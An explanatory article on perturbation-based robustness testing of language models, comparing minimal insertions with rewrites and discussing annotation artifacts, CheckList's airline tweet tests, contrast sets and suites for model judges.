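# Minimal edits in robustness tests of language models, and the spurious correlations that larger edits can add

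## What a perturbation test measures and how an edit can mislead it

A language model is a program that takes a text as input and returns a text, a score or a category. Researchers usually evaluate a model on a benchmark, a collection of inputs that each have a label, the correct answer under the task's definition. They report accuracy, the share of inputs the model gets right. In a robustness test, the tester also makes a perturbation, a deliberate change to an input text, and compares the model's output before and after it. If the edit changes the correct answer, the output should change to match, and otherwise it should stay the same.

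Either comparison depends on knowing what the edit changed. To test whether a patient's gender affects a model's medical advice, a tester has to change the gender and as little else as possible, because the model may respond to any other change. This is the usual argument for preferring a minimal edit, which changes as few words as the test's purpose allows, to a rewrite, which rewords much or all of the text.

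### Why accuracy on held-out data can mislead

Developers commonly collect one dataset, train a model on most of it and test the model on the rest. This helps detect memorization, but it does not detect reliance on patterns that come from the writers' habits, because those patterns appear in both parts.

SNLI, a 2015 dataset for natural language inference, is a well-documented case. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Crowd workers received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the workers took shortcuts to write quickly. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and many of the photos showed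 dogs, so "cat" was an easy way to write something false. As a result, "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) stresses that this is true of the test data as well as the training data. A model that has learned to rule out entailment whenever "cat" appears therefore loses almost no accuracy on the test.

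Gururangan and colleagues tested how far such shortcuts go by training a simple classifier, which treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. The classifier could not infer anything without the premises, yet it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. No single word accounts for this, since the five words most closely tied to contradiction each occur in only 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradiction hypotheses. Sentence length also helps, because neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short. The team then split the test set into examples the classifier got right (easy) and examples it got wrong (hard). The best of three full inference models scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard score is still about twice the chance rate, so the model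 had learned something about inference, but the overall score overstated how much.

Data written by a language model has this problem too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses reached 88% accuracy on examples written by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI itself.

Patterns like these are artifacts, which are spurious correlations introduced when a dataset is made. Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on what the test is for. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) grant that someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately has good reason to use the word "amazing", since it really is more common in positive ones. But they argue that if the aim is to test language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label, because a competent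 reader knows that "amazing" can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence.

Under the strict definition, an artifact is a word whose labels depart from an even split by more than chance would explain, so artifacts can be counted. Gardner and colleagues also model how an artifact arises. Suppose there are two labels, and a writer discards, with probability *r*, any example that pairs a certain word with the negative label. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share of positives is 1/(2 − *r*), which rises from one half with no bias (*r* = 0) to two thirds at *r* = 0.5. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data the same way leaves the artifact in place and only makes it easier to detect.

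The same thing happens in post-training, when developers turn a general language model into an assistant by training it on example requests and responses. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, an assistant whose training data are public. It tends to end solutions to mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The pattern occurs in more than 100,000 of its training examples, and the phrase follows 93% of the time when a problem has parts numbered "1." and "2.". When the team removed the phrase from the training data, the model stopped producing it.

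That quirk doesn't reduce accuracy, but others do. Murray and colleagues took 1,500 logical reasoning questions and gave them the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with headings such as "Context:". The model's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. A comparison model, Qwen2-7B, barely changed on the same questions. Without that comparison, one could have concluded that accuracy fell because the new layout made the questions harder.

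### Label-preserving and label-changing edits

An edit is label-preserving if the correct answer should stay the same, and label-changing if the correct answer should change. The edits below are to a hotel review that reads "The staff were friendly and the room was clean", in a task that sorts reviews into positive and negative. They include an insertion of each kind. The last column gives the size of the edit on a scale from 0 to 1.

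| Edit | Edited sentence | Correct label | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | The staff were friendly and the room was clean last Tuesday. | positive | 0.18 |
| Insertion | The staff were not friendly and the room was not clean. | negative | 0.18 |
| Word replacement | The staff were polite and the room was tidy. | positive | 0.22 |
| Deletion | Staff were friendly and room was clean. | positive | 0.22 |
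| Rewrite | Everyone at the desk was lovely, and they kept our room spotless. | positive | 0.83 |

An insertion adds words without changing the original ones. CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language systems, adds phrases to airline tweets, for example. Deletion keeps the meaning here but makes the sentence read like a hurried note. The rewrite keeps the label, but it is longer and warmer, and it calls the staff "the people at the desk". If a model rates the rewritten review higher, the tester cannot tell which of these differences is responsible.

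Even very small label-preserving edits can expose a fault. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, "Is 2+5=7?" twenty times, and every time it replied that the sum was wrong. When they put brackets around "2+5", it never said this. Label-changing edits expose the opposite fault, in which a model keeps its answer when it should change it. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses both kinds of edit on school mathematics problems. Six families of edits preserve the answer, and a seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to refuse.

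Testers often summarize the results as a flip rate, the share of inputs on which the model's answer changes after an edit. Accuracy can hide these flips, because an edit that makes some answers wrong may correct others. Tran (2026) reports an example in *perturber*, a catalog of 68 perturbations. Swapping easily confused words into science questions left accuracy almost unchanged on every model tested, but changed around fifty answers per model.

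### How large an edit is

The usual measure is the normalized edit distance, which is the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer text. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. The normalized distance is 0 for identical texts and 1 when nothing lines up. The rewritten hotel review has twelve words and takes ten edits, so its normalized distance is 0.83. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the measure to words, as the table above does, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) subtracts it from one to get a closeness score.

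Other researchers count characters or tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model divides its input). *Compared to What?* (2026) pairs gender swaps in medical questions with paraphrases that change the same percentage of tokens. Each paraphrase is a matched control, a harmless edit used to measure how much a model reacts to any change at all.

In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) edited social media claims the way users do and measured the size of each edit as a distance in tokens. They used two datasets and, for most types of edit, compared a light version with a heavy one.

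| Edit to the claim | CheckThat22 | FactCheckTweet |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalization only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Named entities replaced: at least one / all | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.21 / 0.63 |
| Negation: single / double | 0.65 / 0.90 | 0.11 / 0.31 |
| Typos and slang: fewest / most | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.95 |
| Rewrite by a language model: least / most changed | 0.52 / 0.66 | 0.58 / 0.86 |
| Change of dialect (four dialects) | 0.63 to 0.68 | 0.71 to 0.75 |

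Even the lightest rewrites changed about half of the text. The scores in the other rows partly reflect the tokenizer used for the measurement. It ignores case, so putting a whole claim in capitals counts as no change. It also splits a misspelled word into several unfamiliar tokens, which is part of why typos score high.

Adding one "not" should be a small edit, as it is in FactCheckTweet, so the negation distance of 0.65 in CheckThat22 is odd. It would mean that the model making the edits reworded most of the claim. The figure may instead come from a single short claim. Outside the dialect rows, many of the word-overlap scores that Magomere and colleagues print beside these distances are simple fractions such as 81.25% and 66.67%, which one short claim easily produces but an average over hundreds of claims hardly ever does. Those rows are best treated as rough.

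A request for a light edit does not guarantee one, so Golsefid classifies each edited problem by the measured size of the edit rather than the size requested. Edit size is also a poor guide to whether the meaning changed. In the hotel example, adding "last Tuesday" and adding "not" twice are equally large edits, but only the second reverses the review. Tran had a language model judge whether edited texts kept their meaning, and its judgments correlated only modestly with edit distance (−0.37). The typical edit distance ranged from 0.13 for character changes to 0.52 for rewrites by a model. A small edit distance shows that little text changed, but the tester still has to check whether the label is correct.

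### Two ways an edit can add a spurious correlation

Edits can cause problems across a whole dataset or within a single pair of texts, and a set of edits can have one of these problems severely without having the other.

If editors favor a particular word or position, it can come to predict the label across the dataset. Suppose a tester turns a thousand positive hotel reviews into negative ones by inserting "not". Each pair is clean, because its two reviews differ only by a word or two that reverse the meaning. But the edited reviews contain "not" far more often than the originals do, and all of them are negative. A model that treats "not" as a sign of a negative review will pass the test without working out what the word applies to, and a model trained on the edited reviews will learn that rule. Position can also come to predict the label if the editors always add their words at the end.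 Gardner and colleagues warn that biased editing can introduce artifacts even into data that had none. Testers can start to address this by counting how often each word appears with each label across the whole set, since the problem isn't visible in any single pair.

Within a pair, the danger is an off-target change, meaning anything the edit alters besides the target attribute, the one property it is meant to change. The original and the edited text form a counterfactual pair, and the tester reads the difference between the two outputs as the effect of the target attribute. *VoirDire* (2026), on language models that judge other texts, breaks this difference into four parts:

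- the effect of the intended change
- the effect of any accidental change to the quality being judged
- the effect of everything else the rewrite altered
- noise in the judge

The tester wants to measure the first part but observes only the sum. Testing more pairs will average out the noise, but not the effect of off-target changes that go in the same direction each time, such as when a rewriting model makes every text a little longer and more polished.

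Short edits can have this problem too. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) describes swapping the group named in a comment, an edit that should leave the comment's toxicity unchanged. A language model acting as judge found that toxicity did change in about half of the swaps in one direction. But the judge also rejected between 28% and 56% of harmless control edits, depending on the dataset, so the true share may well be lower. Still, an insult can be more or less toxic when aimed at a different group, even if the edit replaces only one word.

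Both problems are reasons to prefer minimal insertion. It keeps every original word, so any artifacts in the text remain, and their removal cannot explain a change in the output. Gardner and colleagues give a similar reason for the small edits in contrast sets, which experts make to change the right answer. An artifact stays in both versions, so a model that relies on it will answer both alike and get one wrong. The tester can also list everything an insertion adds, which is hardly possible with the rewrites now common in tests of reward models, the models that score other models' answers. In a label-preserving test, the tester can insert the same phrase into texts of every label, so that it predicts none of them. Language models do not limit themselves to insertion by default. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) explicitly forbids the model to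 "fix" or "improve" the original when it inserts a sentence. An insertion still makes the text longer and can sound out of place. It also cannot replace what is already there, so a tester who wants to turn "he" into "she" needs another kind of edit.

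## CheckList: phrases added to airline tweets

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method with accompanying software for testing language models on one skill at a time. Several of its tests take a real tweet and add a short phrase or a link. Others replace words in tweets from the same collection, which allows a rough comparison of insertion with replacement.

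### Capabilities, test types and templates

A tester using CheckList fills in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as vocabulary, negation, the handling of names or the order of events. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities and expect testers to add their own. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple examples with known labels, much like a unit test in software.
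- An invariance test makes a label-preserving edit, after which the model's prediction should stay the same.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the prediction in a known direction or to a known label.

Testers can write the short examples with templates. In "I NEGATION VERB the THING", the first slot takes phrases such as "didn't" and "can't say I", the second takes positive verbs, and the third takes nouns such as "food" and "flight". The software produces every combination. It comes with word lists for names, cities, nationalities and religions, and it can use a language model to suggest words for a blank. The tester sorts these suggestions into positive, negative and neutral. The list of names is biased toward those found on Wikipedia because it comes from Wikidata, according to the code page for *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020).

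Templates can test a single skill that ordinary test data mix with others. BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models trained further on film reviews, correctly labeled 91.5% and 93.9% of the review sentences that contained a negation. But when a template put the negation at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed on 84.8% of the sentences and RoBERTa on 7.2%. Film reviews presumably give other clues to the writer's opinion, so BERT could often label a negated sentence correctly without working out what the negation applied to.

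A template can also change only the order of two names. Ribeiro and colleagues used sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" to test a version of BERT trained for reading comprehension, asking it who the doctor was. It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the names were swapped, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time.

Invariance and directional tests usually start from existing texts. The tester applies a perturbation function, which takes a text and returns one or more edited versions. The CheckList package includes functions that change names, add typos and negate sentences, and testers can write others in a few lines of code.

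### Results on the airline tweets

Ribeiro and colleagues applied such functions to unlabeled tweets addressed to airlines to test sentiment analysis, the task of classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral. In November 2019 they tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The failure rates are now out of date, but later suites still use the same kinds of test.

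In one directional test, the program adds an insult such as "You are lame." or "I abhor you." to the end of each tweet. A model fails if it scores the edited tweet over 0.1 more positive than the original. Another test adds praise such as "You are brilliant.", and a model fails if the score falls by over 0.1.

In the invariance tests, the program adds a random link or Twitter handle, or replaces a location, a person's name or a neutral word such as "the". A model fails only if its prediction changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1, so the failure rate is a flip rate that excludes flips with smaller changes in probability.

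The table gives failure rates in percent. The last row is a minimum functionality test made of short sentences such as "I despised that aircraft".

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult added | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Praise added | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Random link or handle added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Location replaced | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
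| Person's name replaced | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Neutral word replaced | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Two neighboring characters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Short sentences with strong sentiment | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Google's service scored more than a third of the tweets as clearly more positive after the insult was added. Vocabulary may be part of the reason, since the service also misjudged 15.0% of the short sentences. But RoBERTa classified nearly all the short sentences correctly and still scored 13.2% of the tweets as more positive after the insult. It evidently could classify words of this kind in short sentences but had trouble combining them with the rest of a tweet.

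BERT's 0.0% failure rate on the insult test is less impressive than it looks, because a model passes if its score falls or stays the same. A model that treats "lame" as a negative keyword also passes, and BERT's failures on negated sentences suggest that it relied heavily on keywords. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar point about their fairness tests, where passing shows only that a model is not unfair enough to fail.

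Adding a link or handle keeps every original word, but for every model except Google's it changed more predictions than replacing a location or a name did. The difference is clearest for Amazon's service, where adding links and handles changed 24.8% of predictions, compared with 14.8% for replacing locations and 9.1% for replacing names. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The name of the released test file suggests 500 cases per test, and with that many cases a rate near 10% is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way.

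The invariance failure rates also depend on how a model's scores are distributed. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on only two labels, so the team counted a tweet as neutral if its probability of positive sentiment was between one third and two thirds. If a model scores most tweets near 0 or 1, its scores will rarely cross those boundaries, whatever the program adds. A model can therefore have a low failure rate either because the link has little effect on its scores or because its scores are extreme.

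### What the design controls

Like other insertions, the added phrases and links have the advantage of leaving the original tweet intact. BERT had been trained to classify sentiment on film reviews and may well have handled hashtags, flight numbers and airline slang poorly, but these were the same before and after the edit. They can still affect a model's response to the added phrase.

Replacing words offers less protection against unintended changes in meaning. In one example, a customer wants an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, and the program changes "Cuba" to "Canada". The label probably stays the same, but the wish no longer makes much sense, because airlines have flown to Canada for decades. Another replacement changes "the nightmare continues" to "our nightmare continues", which makes the complaint a little more personal.

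The expectation is also relative, so nobody has to decide how positive "@JetBlue all day" is. Two readers who disagree about that can still agree that adding "I abhor you" doesn't make the tweet more positive. The test therefore needs no new labels and can run on as many tweets as the tester can collect. The margin of 0.1 keeps trivial score changes from counting as failures.

### The reasons for editing existing texts

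In CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues perturb existing texts mainly because a perturbation function, though harder to write than a single example, produces many test cases at once. They add that such tests work on unlabeled, naturally occurring text, whereas hand-built test sets tend to be small and unlike real data. They do not give avoiding spurious correlations as a reason for keeping the edits small.

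Other parts of the CheckList paper do discuss misleading patterns in data. The paper notes that held-out data contain the same biases as the training data, and it recommends minimum functionality tests for catching models that rely on shortcuts. It also says that writing examples from scratch helps with phenomena that are rare or "confounded in the original dataset". That is a reason to use templates, but it has no bearing on how much of an existing text a tester should change.

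CheckList also includes some larger edits. In a test of whether two questions ask the same thing, one function keeps only the first word and the named entities of a question and has RoBERTa fill in everything between them. The airline tests are a good illustration of the case for minimal insertion as a guard against spurious correlations, but the evidence for it has to come from other work.

The CheckList paper includes a study in which 18 practitioners each had two hours to test a model. Those working without CheckList wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth investigating. Those given the list of capabilities and the templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs. Templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198. But all participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study does not show how much the perturbation functions help.

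### What the added phrases leave open

The insults and compliments are stock phrases, and they can sound odd in a tweet. Few customers would write "@JetBlue all day. I abhor you." A sample test on the code page adds phrases such as "Anyway, I thought it was bad." to film reviews. This works slightly better because "Anyway" signals a change of direction, but the result contradicts itself when the original review is "I really liked this movie."

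A positive phrase can read as sarcasm when added to a negative tweet. If "You are brilliant." follows a complaint about a delay, a model is right to lower its sentiment score, but the test counts this as a failure. Insults such as "You are lame." cause this problem less often, because people seldom mean them as compliments when they write to an airline.

The expected direction also assumes that sentiment adds up across sentences. Suppose a service scores each sentence separately and reports the average. On a scale where 1 is fully positive, a furious tweet scores 0.05 and "You are lame." scores 0.35. The average is 0.20, 0.15 higher than the tweet alone, so the service fails the test even though it scored both sentences as negative. Google's 34.6% could include cases like this, and the failure rate doesn't distinguish them from real misreadings.

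Added length is another possible cause. If a model's scores drift upward whenever a text gets longer, it will fail on insults and pass on praise. Google's service failed nearly three times as often on insults as on praise, which fits an upward drift. Microsoft's failed more often on praise, which fits a downward one. Both results also fit other explanations. A control that added a neutral sentence of the same length and applied the same 0.1 rule would help test this. The link test comes closest to such a control, but it has a different failure rule, so its failure rate can't simply be subtracted from the rates for insults and praise.

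Later work supports using such a control. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose "he" or "she" for one of two people in a sentence, such as a mechanic who has repaired a customer's car. They then added a sentence before it in which "his" or "her" referred to the customer. That pronoun carries no information about the mechanic, but it became the best predictor of the pronoun the models chose. With the extra sentence, the link between the models' choices and gender stereotypes weakened or disappeared. Kumar and colleagues also tried unrelated sentences without pronouns to measure the effect of adding any text at all.

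The airline tests always add phrases at the end of a tweet, so the results don't show how an insult in the middle would affect a model. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) varies both the position of a small change in meaning and the text around it, and measures how a model's similarity scores respond. Related questions about placement apply to reading-comprehension tests that add distractor sentences.

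### Later test suites for language models

In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) adapted CheckList's capabilities to test in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. They edited 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions, mostly by hand. One insertion turns "I'm so tired" into "Not sure how it was like before but now I'm so tired". With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed this test on 42 of the 50 messages and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 37.

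Several of the edits change more than they should. In a fairness test, "The traffic is heavy" became "She thinks the traffic is heavy", and the predicted sentiment went from negative to neutral. Racharak and colleagues see this as possible gender stereotyping, but the edit also turns a statement into a report of someone's opinion, which could easily account for the change. Comparing "She thinks" with "He thinks" would isolate gender. GPT-4o also changed its answer to a question about seating every US Chief Justice on a plane when the question specified female Chief Justices. The United States has never had a female Chief Justice, so the edit made the question strange.

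The negation tests have a similar fault. Under their rule, negation should reverse the answer, but one of the examples changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means almost the same thing. On questions without supporting context, negation had the lowest pass rates for both models, between 60% and 68%, but some of the answers marked as failures may be correct.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, tested language models on a much larger scale. They collected 191 expected relations between inputs and outputs from earlier papers. One is that adding positive or negative text should move the sentiment in that direction, as in the airline tests. They implemented 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. They used ordinary code for simple edits, such as adding a sentence, and Hermes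 2 for paraphrases and other complex edits, even though it was also one of the models being tested.

The models violated the expected relation in 18% of the tests on average. The researchers read 967 of the violations and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. For example, one program for adding misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same group, says that the ambiguity of language makes false alarms hard to avoid.

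One of the 36 relations makes no edit, and the models still violated it in 10% of tests. The rate was 11% after adding an irrelevant sentence at the end and 17% after a paraphrase. These relations cover somewhat different mixes of tasks, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Even so, most of the violations after an added sentence could come from randomness in the answers or from errors in the software that compares them. Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness is not a major concern, because 62% of the failing cases failed again in most of ten runs. That may be true for the strongest edits, but it is hard to accept for the added sentence, since its violation rate was close to the rate with no edit.

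### Suites for model judges, and how they check their edits

Researchers now apply the same kinds of test to model judges, the language models that grade other models' answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source package from the research organization RAND that relies much more on rewriting than CheckList does. GPT-4o mini paraphrases, lengthens or shortens each answer, or rewrites it to deserve the opposite grade. Other tests change only the layout, for example by adding blank lines or indentation. Gemini 3 Pro checks whether a rewrite has the intended grade, and a person can then accept, edit or reject it.

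Human reviewers made no changes to the rewrites for three of the four benchmarks. The fourth consists of long transcripts of AI agents at work. One test on it called for edits that made an agent break a rule, and reviewers had to correct 14 of those 16 transcripts. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety guardrails of the rewriting model.

They conclude that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording. On about ten school essays graded from 1 to 6, four judges gave the expected grade to 60.0% of the paraphrases but only 35.0% to 52.5% of the essays with a new layout. However, when the harness resubmitted essays without any edit, the judges gave the expected grade only 37.5% of the time, so the layout results are about what one would expect if layout had no effect. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about security risks, the order was reversed, with 57.5% for paraphrases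 and 72.5% to 82.5% for layout changes. The harness edits only the answers that a judge grades, whereas *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests changes to the grading instructions.

Some testers restrict their edits so that less checking is needed. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) changes only spelling and punctuation. It assumes that each text keeps its label after the edit, and acknowledges that nobody verified this for each text. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) edits both the quality being judged and surface features, and screens the edits with acceptance tests. It warns that some qualities have no well-defined minimal edit, and that its method cannot measure those.

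Tran's catalog, perturber, separates 16 rewrites by a language model from the edits that code makes identically every time. A judge model rated the meaning as unchanged in every formatting and padding edit (padding puts extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around a text) and in 74% of word-level edits. The average was 67% for edits intended to preserve meaning and 15% for a comparison group of edits meant to change the content. The judge gave low marks to edits that put an emotional plea before the text, so inserting text may not preserve the meaning. These figures come from only six input texts, far fewer than fuller audits of whether rewrites preserve meaning use.

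*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) contains the closest descendant of the "You are lame." test. In *SANE*, an AI agent designs tests for each judge. One test adds belittling language to a neutral text and requires that the toxicity score not fall by more than a small tolerance. The agent writes the addition to suit the text, whereas the airline tests use stock phrases. In the published example, the agent takes a summary of a neighborhood energy program and adds a sentence comparing a local association to a daycare room.

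That sentence adds 43 words to the original 29, so the normalized edit distance is 0.60. Although the edit only inserts text, it is as large as many rewrites, and it adds a new speaker and new claims along with the insult.

Ludwick and Hsiao check the generated tests in three steps, each by majority vote of three GPT-5.2 responses. The type of edit suited the judge's purpose in 81% of cases. Of the texts generated for those cases, 71% contained the edit, and the expected relation applied to 99% of the texts that did. Overall, 57% of the potential cases passed all three checks. As in Cho and colleagues' manual review, the weakest step was making the edit correctly. People did not review the generated cases, so the error rate of the GPT-5.2 votes is unknown.

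The toxicity test also keeps a weakness of the 2020 design. Because the original text is neutral, a reasonable judge will already give it a toxicity score near zero, with almost no room to fall. A judge that misses the belittling sentence entirely will therefore pass, unless the tester requires the score to rise.

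## Contrast sets: small expert edits that change the right answer

A model can pass the insult tests in CheckList and *SANE* by ignoring the insult. If an edit changes the correct answer, a model that ignores the edit gets the edited text wrong. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed routinely adding such edits to benchmarks. After collecting a dataset, its creators would slightly edit items from the test set, usually so that the label changes. The edited versions of an item form its contrast set.

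One example comes from NLVR2, a dataset that tests whether a model can correctly label a sentence about two photos as true or false. The original sentence correctly describes two chow dogs standing face to face. It becomes false if an editor changes "chow dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three". The editor can also keep the sentence and replace one of the photos.

### Local decision boundaries and contrast consistency

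Datasets leave out many kinds of text, and nobody can fill all the gaps, so contrast sets cover only the area around existing test items. Gardner and colleagues define the local decision boundary around a text *x* as all nearby texts with their correct labels, {(*x′*, *y′*) : *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε}, where *d* is a distance between texts and ε is the limit on what counts as near. A contrast set is any sample of these texts, usually with labels different from that of *x*.

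A model's contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it answers the original and every edited version correctly, so one mistake fails the whole set.

The definition depends on an unspecified distance. In practice, the experts judged whether an edited text was similar enough to the original, so ε has no numerical value and the size of the edits varies a good deal.

### Why unchanged words predict nothing

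The edits should be small so that, in the paper's words, they "preserve whatever lexical/syntactic artifacts are present" and catch models that rely on those artifacts. Counting words shows how much small edits help.

If an editor makes a 50-word positive review negative by replacing three words, and no word repeats within either version, the other 47 words appear in one positive text and one negative text, so none of them predicts the label. Only the three removed words, which appear only in the positive version, and the three added words, which appear only in the negative one, can predict it. If the editor replaces 40 words instead, 10 words appear under both labels and 80 under only one. Over 500 pairs, the three-word edits leave 3,000 places where an editor's habits could create a new correlation, compared with 40,000 for the 40-word edits.

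The same reasoning gives a formula for a whole dataset. Suppose a word appears in both versions of *n* pairs and in only one version of *k* other pairs, and that a share *q* of those *k* texts are positive. The share of positives among all texts containing the word is then (*n* + *qk*)/(2*n* + *k*). If "film" appears in both versions of 400 pairs and only in the positive version of 20, the share is 420/820, or 51%. If "perfect" appears in both versions of 10 pairs and only in the positive version of 30, the share is 40/50, or 80%. Small edits keep *k* low for most words, but editors can still use a few favorite words repeatedly.

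The balance holds only when the tester counts the originals along with the edited texts. On a task with two answers, a model that uses only the unchanged words scores 50% on the pairs and has a consistency of zero. On the edited texts alone, its accuracy is 100% minus its accuracy on the originals.

Writing several edits of one original also upsets the balance. BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, has 339 edited questions for 70 originals. If an original's answer is "yes" and it has five edits whose answers are all "no", each unchanged word appears once with "yes" and five times with "no". Starting with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" originals corrects this for common words, but not for a name that appears only in one original and its edits.

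Editing in both directions helps with editors' habits that are unrelated to the label. If editors tend to lengthen texts, for instance, they then lengthen texts with both labels equally. Editing in both directions doesn't help with a word such as "perfect", which editors add when making a review positive and remove when making it negative.

### How small the IMDb edits are

The experts who edited film reviews from IMDb aimed to change as little as possible while keeping each review coherent. In one negative review of 35 words, they changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick" to "quite happy", a normalized edit distance of 0.06, counted in words. The edited review is positive but still mentions that the film "got a bad review in the paper", so a model that treats "bad" as a negative keyword may misclassify the review.

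Edits made with the same aim can be much larger, as another pair shows. In the original review, a director's effort adds up to "so very little" and the film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience". In the positive version, the effort has "come to fruition" and the film "creates a deep connection". The premise changes from "promising" to "perfect" and the gags from "copious" to "hilarious". The printed excerpt shrinks from 51 words to 40, and only 30 words stay the same, for a normalized distance of 0.41, about seven times that of the shorter review.

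Sentiment is spread throughout a film review, so reversing it often requires many changes. The new words tend to be plainly positive or negative, which makes it easier for a model to label the edited review from keywords alone. Finding out whether this created artifacts across the edited IMDb reviews requires counting words.

Other tasks allow much smaller edits. In MATRES, the model has to decide which of two events in a news story came first, and changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order. In the parsing dataset, the model has to work out which word a phrase belongs to. When "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders" becomes "The clerics demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase starting with "with" describes "demanded" instead of "talks".

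### Scores and costs for the ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested each set on one model that was at or near the best available at the time. The table gives scores in percent. The last column shows the team's reported working times, converted to hours per 1,000 edited items.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency | Hours per 1,000 |
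|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Sentences about two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | 8 to 33 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 119 |
| MATRES | Order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 62 |
| UD English | Parsing | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 167 to 250 |
| PERSPECTRUM | For or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 50 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 17 |
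| Quoref | Who a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 50 |
| ROPES | Applying causes to new cases | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 67 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 47 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 19 |

The datasets use different measures of correctness, so the rows are not directly comparable. The paper estimates that, for many benchmarks, one person can produce roughly 1,000 edited items in about a week. Assuming a 40-hour week, NLVR2, DROP and MC-TACO meet that estimate and several others come close, but IMDb would take about three weeks. Parsing would take at least four, because the editor has to find a suitable sentence, think of a natural replacement and then annotate the grammar again.

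Every model did worse on the edited items, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Gardner and colleagues conclude that models had overfit to artifacts in the existing datasets, which is too strong for IMDb. A model whose predictions didn't change with the edits would have scored 6.2% on the edited reviews. BERT scored 84.2%, so most of its predictions did change. But those changes may have come from words such as "hilarious", so the score doesn't show that BERT understood the reviews.

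The models' scores might also have fallen because the edited items were harder. To check, members of the team answered at least 100 original items and the matching edited ones from each of four datasets, avoiding edits they had written themselves. Their scores were lower on the edited items by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. Difficulty explains little of the model's 15.2-point drop on ROPES, but it could explain nearly half of the 15.1-point drop on Quoref. The team did not include DROP and MC-TACO in this comparison, although the models' scores fell most on those datasets.

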